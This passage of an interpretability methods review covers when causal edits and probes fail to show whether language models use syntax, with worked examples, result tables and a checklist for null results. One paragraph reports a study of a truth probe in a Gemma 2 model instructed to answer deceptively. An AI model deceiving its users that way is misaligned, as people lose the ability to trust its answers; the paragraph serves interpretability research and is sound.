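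An edited embedding may be unlike any that the model produces from real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this with three common techniques, including a variant of DAS and edits that add the average difference between two classes. They still regard some of these edits as valid, since the unusual part of an embedding doesn't undermine claims about the output if the later layers ignore it. An edit can mislead when it activates a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs, as in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network.

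They give an example with a small network that has four inputs and three hidden units. Each unit outputs zero if its total is negative, and the network chooses class A if the outputs sum to more than zero:

```
unit 1 = 0.75·h₁ + 0.25·h₂ + 0.5·h₄ − 0.5
unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄
```

Class A has two real examples, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the B examples gives:

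| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits switch the answer to A, as intended. But the first does so through unit 3, which is never active for a real example of either class, so we learn nothing from it about how the network normally recognises A.

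Grant and colleagues note that the effect disappears if the edited embedding is moved to the nearest point between real A examples. They take this to confirm that the effect came from leaving the normal range. But that nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A examples, and the network gives it a sum of 0, so it doesn't count as A either. An experimenter who kept every edit within this range would get a null result even though the network does use these inputs to tell the classes apart.

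Reporting how unusual the edited embeddings are is probably better than forcing them back toward normal ones. Grant and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another, and compare it with the distance between two samples of normal embeddings. For a parse edit, embeddings of unambiguous sentences with the target parse might be a suitable comparison. Grant and colleagues also recommend testing an edit in different contexts, since it can appear harmless in one and change the answer in another.

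### An improvement for the wrong reason

An edit can pass many of these checks and change the output as hoped, but still work by a different mechanism than intended. Punglia and colleagues examined a proposal to improve a model's mathematical reasoning by suppressing language-specific information in its middle layers, based on the idea that this information interferes with reasoning that all languages share.

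They tested 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school-level maths problems in each of 11 languages. The table shows the version that raised accuracy most and the one that gave the most correct answers in the right language:

| | Correct answers | Answers in the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Highest accuracy | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
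| Most answers with both | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The first edit raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, but nearly a fifth of the answers were no longer in the problem's language. To test whether the change of language alone could explain the gain, the researchers used the unedited model and kept the problems in their original languages, but wrote the worked examples and the answer prompt in English or Chinese. On the nine other languages, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points with English and 3.4 with Chinese, and most of the answers switched language too. So the edit may have helped mainly by switching the model to a language in which it does maths better.

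The proposed mechanism may still be right, since the last edit in the table gained 1.6 points on the combined measure with almost no change of language, though the researchers picked that edit using the same problems they tested it on. But separating the two explanations required a second measurement and an unedited comparison as well as accuracy.

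## Deciding whether a remaining null result is real

An edit can pass all of these checks and still leave the output unchanged. This is evidence that the model doesn't use the property only if the edit would have changed the output of a model that did. In the three cases below, researchers could decode syntax but found that it had little or no apparent effect on the models' behavior. Each result supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to.

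### Inference models that did not react

The dropout probes that changed a question-answering BERT's output had no visible effect on two BERT models fine-tuned for natural language inference. These models label each pair of sentences as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neither. Tucker and colleagues trained one model on a large general collection of sentence pairs and the other on the same collection plus HANS, a dataset designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This gives the wrong answer for the pair "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced."

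The first test used ambiguous prompts, such as "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" followed by "The keys are green." The second sentence follows from the first if "which are green" describes the keys, but not if it describes only the cabinets. The researchers edited the first sentence towards each parse, using distance probes with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 and loss targets from 0.05 to 0.3. No edit shifted the models' probabilities by more than 1%.

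Tucker and colleagues took this as a sign that neither model uses syntax. But both models answered "entailment" to every prompt, before and after editing, and if they were very confident, a 1% threshold could hide a large effect. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 99.9% and an edit divides the odds of that answer by ten. The probability falls only to 99.0%. Starting from 90%, the same edit would lower it to 47%.

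The second test used 486 prompts from HANS, and the edit injected the correct parse of the first sentence. Neither model's accuracy changed significantly, but the null result means something different for each model.

The model without HANS training answered "entailment" every time and was right on half the prompts, so a correct parse could have raised its accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. It also gave the wrong answers without any edit, as we would expect from a model that matches words and ignores structure. A true negative is the better explanation for this model, at least on prompts of this kind.

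The HANS-trained model already scored 99%, so it made only about five mistakes that a correct parse could fix. Its score would have shown almost no change even if it relied entirely on syntax. The high score is also weak evidence that the model uses syntax, because HANS builds its sentences from templates and the model had trained on them. It could have learned from word order, without a parse tree, that a noun right after "near" is not the one that danced. Whether this model uses syntax therefore remains an open question.

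Injecting a wrong parse would be a better test, because a model at 99% accuracy has plenty of room to get worse. The edit could make "actor" the subject of "danced". Damage to the embeddings might also lower accuracy, so the experimenter would need a control edit of the same length that changes a different link but not the subject. If only the first edit made the model accept "The actor danced", that would be good evidence that the model uses syntax.

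The edits may also have come too late at some layers. Tucker and colleagues changed only the first sentence's embeddings. By the later layers, the model may already have copied the relevant information from that sentence into the embeddings of the second sentence and of the marker at the start of the input, which BERT classifiers usually use to produce their answer. Lasri and colleagues found a similar transfer of grammatical number from nouns to verbs. Late editing can't explain the null results at the earliest layers, though.

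### Bracket sequences with a known solution

With English sentences, it is often unclear what a model has to compute to get the right answer. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this problem in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* by training small transformers on nested brackets. In the sequence `([{}])`, each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. The depth, or number of open brackets, is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 after each successive bracket.

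Their main model had two layers, one attention head per layer and embeddings of 64 numbers. It learned sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Its long-distance accuracy was close to 100%, meaning that it correctly predicted nearly all closing brackets whose matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

A depth probe trained on the final layer's embeddings predicted depths that had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depths. A distance probe trained on the same embeddings was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.35 and a larger squared error than always guessing the average distance would have given.

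Deleting the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in four harder versions of the task. For distance, the researchers deleted between 2 and 64 directions and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions:

| Directions deleted | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
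| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

(Deleting all 64 leaves nothing of the embedding, so that comparison is meaningless.)

Attention gave a very different result. At each closing bracket, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. In the harder versions of the task, blocking that attention link lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses the link to the matching bracket but does not need depth and distance, even though both can be decoded.

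The random deletions show that this test, unlike the ambiguous inference prompts, could easily detect damage. They also show that the directions found by the distance probe matter less to the output than random ones do. Deleting 16 or 32 distance directions did lower accuracy, by amounts that varied widely between runs, but the results don't show whether the model lost distance information or something else held in the same directions. A distance signal could therefore still be spread over too many directions for a small deletion to remove, although Sharma and colleagues argue that the comparison with random deletions rules this out.

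A more serious problem is that the deletions seem to have been made in the final layer's embeddings, where the probes read, after attention had already found the matching bracket. Another experiment in the paper shows when attention finds the match. The researchers changed the type of one opening bracket, which made the model predict the wrong closing bracket, and then restored the original internal state at one point in the network at a time. Restoring it at the closing position repaired none of the errors when done before the second layer's attention, and all of them when done just afterwards.

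Depth could well help a model find the matching bracket. After `([{}`, the depth is 2, and the bracket to close is `[`, the latest opening bracket that brought the depth to 2. A model that searched this way would no longer need depth once it had found the bracket, so deleting depth at the end would have no effect.

An appendix to the paper supports this possibility. Attention turns each embedding into a query and a key and compares them. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. Sharma and colleagues accept that the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable information. The result is only suggestive, because they don't report a random control for this edit and random deletions were very harmful elsewhere in this small network.

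They also ran what amounts to a positive control by editing information the model must use, the type of the bracket to be closed. A probe identified this type from the embeddings with perfect accuracy. Deleting the direction it found did far less damage than blocking the attention link, which they take as a sign that the model uses this information in attention rather than in the embedding. But the model can't choose the right closing bracket without information about its type, and the restoration experiment shows that the embedding at the closing position is enough to determine the answer. The deletion must have left a usable copy behind, so the method could also have missed depth.

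Jiang (2026) found in *Refit the Probe* that such misses are common. He trained four-layer networks of several designs on tasks that included reporting the current depth of a bracket sequence and tracking parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even). Each network had to output the property that the probe read, so any finding that it did not use the property would be wrong.

Deleting a single probe direction rarely removed the information. In a transformer trained on brackets, a new probe had an accuracy of 1.000 before and after the deletion. On parity and a similar task with six possible states, deleting one direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by between 0% and 4.9%, which researchers would usually interpret as a null result. Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. In nine of the ten combinations of task and network, this reduced above-chance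 accuracy by between 78% and 98%, while random deletions of the same size lowered it by less than 4%.

One run still gave a null result. It used a parity network of the Mamba type, which updates a running state instead of using attention. After INLP deleted 23 directions, a new probe's accuracy fell to 51.4%, almost exactly chance, but the network lost no accuracy. Parity was the answer the network had to give, so the information must have survived in a form that the linear probe could not read. If we hadn't known the task, the same result would have looked like ideal evidence that the network ignores parity.

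Sharma and colleagues show that deleting a few distance directions from the final embeddings hardly affects the choice of closing bracket. This doesn't show that depth and distance are decodable but unused, because the model could encode the information redundantly or use it earlier.

The researchers also trained a model of the same design on a task closer to language, matching a verb to its subject despite up to three distracting nouns. The model was about 99% accurate. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the first layer carried part of the information, so the researchers had to block both layers. These results confirm that the attention link matters, but not that decodable information goes unused, because the researchers give no figure for deleting the subject's number, which the model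 needs to do the task.

### Probe scores and grammatical judgements

The third case involves no edits. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether models with more decodable parse trees are better at grammar. One would expect this if models use the trees that probes find.

They tested 32 models with between 14 million and 8 billion parameters on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The researchers also measured how well probes recovered the parse trees of the acceptable sentences, and fitted a line:

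BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score

The three syntactic probes were the usual linear distance probe, a version of it that rotates and rescales the embedding, and a probe that predicted which word each word depends on. A control probe predicted how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. It compared only words with the same part of speech, so that it would learn meaning rather than syntax.

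| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated distance | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Word it depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control (word meaning) | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

None of the slopes is statistically significant, and the control probe predicts grammatical accuracy about as well as the better syntactic probes do. (This is the control trained at the distance probe's best layers. Another version, trained at the best layers of the third probe, had a significant but much smaller slope of 0.043.)

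Among the 13 types of grammar in BLiMP, only anaphor agreement, such as the choice between "herself" and "himself", had a significant relationship with any syntactic probe. The two distance probes predicted accuracy on it with adjusted R² values of 0.27 and 0.36. But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well, at 0.30. Agarwal and colleagues reasonably give little weight to one success among so many comparisons.

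They then looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets. In the sentence about Nina, the critical link in the tree is between "prints" and "aggravate". For most models, in three of the four sets, whether the probe found the critical link matched whether the model got the pair right in only 40–60% of cases.

That agreement rate looks like chance, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose a model gets 95% of pairs right and the probe finds the link in 50% of sentences. Even if the model never fails when the probe finds the link, the two can agree at most 55% of the time. It would be more useful to compare the model's accuracy on sentences where the probe found the link with its accuracy on the rest. A related test in the paper makes a similar comparison using whole trees. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher tree scores on the pairs they got right.

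There are at least three ways to explain these results without concluding that models ignore syntax.

One possible explanation for a null result is that the models or their scores vary too little. With only 32 models, a moderate relationship could easily miss statistical significance. The distance probe's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. The true uncertainty is greater, because many of the models belong to the same families. But this explanation works less well for subject–verb agreement, where the correlation was about −0.20 and the interval runs from −0.51 to only 0.16. BLiMP scores also reflect more than noise. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, finds that models rank in much the same order across different types of grammar.

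Another possibility is that models solve BLiMP without much syntax. The control probe's success with irregular forms suggests that knowledge of individual words matters for some items. But this probably doesn't fully explain agreement across a distracting noun. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* reports that amplifying three attention heads that handle filler-gap dependencies in Pythia 1B raised or maintained accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences. Amplifying them also improved subject–verb agreement, but only in sentences with a distractor in a prepositional phrase or relative clause, where word order helps least and structure matters most.

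The most likely explanation seems to be that tree scores measure the wrong thing. "Prints" is the subject whether the verb is "aggravate" or "aggravates", so a model can have the right tree and still fail to match the verb's number to it. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a linear probe that detects grammaticality itself. The probe was trained on examples from the linguistics literature and could also separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences in BLiMP. Grammaticality is much closer than tree structure to what BLiMP requires. Models might also use syntax mainly through attention, as the bracket models did, in which case a probe's score on the embeddings would be a poor measure of how well they use it.

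Whichever explanation is right, Agarwal and colleagues' comparison between models can't show whether any one model uses syntax. If all 32 models relied on parse trees but differed mainly in vocabulary, tree scores would still not predict their accuracy. Only an edit could distinguish that case from one where no model used the trees.

### Readable long before it affects the output

Work on other properties suggests that probe scores might also fail to predict behaviour because they become nearly perfect early in training and so can't track later changes. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters through eight stages of training, using simple contrasts between answers rather than syntax. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes scored at least 0.99 by step 1,000 in every model. The largest model's own answers started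 at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the last stage, step 143,000.

Xun also pushed the embeddings along the probe's direction and found no significant effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 training steps, the push moved the output the wrong way, and in the fifth it moved it the right way. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models had similar results, but with weaker effects.

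The first finding is fairly solid because it comes from comparing a probe with the model's own output. The second is less certain because the probe's direction may not be the one the model uses. Xun tried stronger pushes, which didn't help, but didn't try a different direction. So the experiment shows that these directions were poor ways to control the models, but leaves open whether the models used the property.

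*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of direction can matter. The researchers studied a probe for whether a statement is true, in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features and deleted 16 at a time. In their main comparison, deleting features that ranked highly for both alignment with the probe and influence on the output flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting features that ranked highly only for alignment flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. But deleting the alignment-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting those that ranked highly on both measures.

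An edit guided by such a probe could therefore change the probe's prediction mainly by altering features that the model hardly uses. The probe's direction still matters, because deleting the whole direction flipped 18% of answers. Testing only the features most closely aligned with it would have shown about a third of that effect, which a researcher might have called negligible.

### A checklist for null results

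The following order puts checks that need no new edits first.

1. Look at the unedited outputs. If the model gives the same answer to every prompt, or is already right almost every time and the edit can only help, use other prompts or edit towards a wrong parse. Record log odds as well as answers, and use a measure that can detect the expected damage. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies a network that solves puzzles, removing one of its internal states barely changed accuracy on individual tokens but cut the rate of valid paths by 32.5%.

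2. Check that the task needs the property. If a rule about word order would produce the same answers, neither a high score nor a null result says much about syntax.

3. Run a positive control. In the same model and at the same layer, edit something that the model must use, such as the type of the bracket it has to close. If that has no effect either, the method isn't working and the original null result is uninformative. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) recommends testing interventions on known positives as well as on features that should do nothing.

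4. Edit before the model has used the information, and edit every word that might hold it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that deleting one feature rarely changed a behaviour known to depend on it, partly because the model could get the same information from other tokens. The researchers pushed the embeddings in both directions along the feature instead.

5. Train a new probe on the edited embeddings. If it can still recover the original value, the edit may have missed a copy, however high its completeness score. Also make sure that the probe reads the same vector that the edit changes. As Jiang points out, standard software for Pythia returns the last layer's output after an extra normalisation step, while an edit to that layer usually takes place before it.

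6. Compare the edit with random ones that delete the same number of directions and move the embeddings equally far. If random edits do more damage, the output is sensitive enough to register an effect, but this doesn't show that the property is unused.

7. Try a method with different blind spots, such as blocking attention links or training an edit on the model's output. A positive result from the second kind of method needs its own controls.

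8. Name the model, layer, words and task in the conclusion, and estimate how often the method misses by trying it on several properties that the model is known to use. The estimate may be too low, because syntax may well be harder to detect than those properties.
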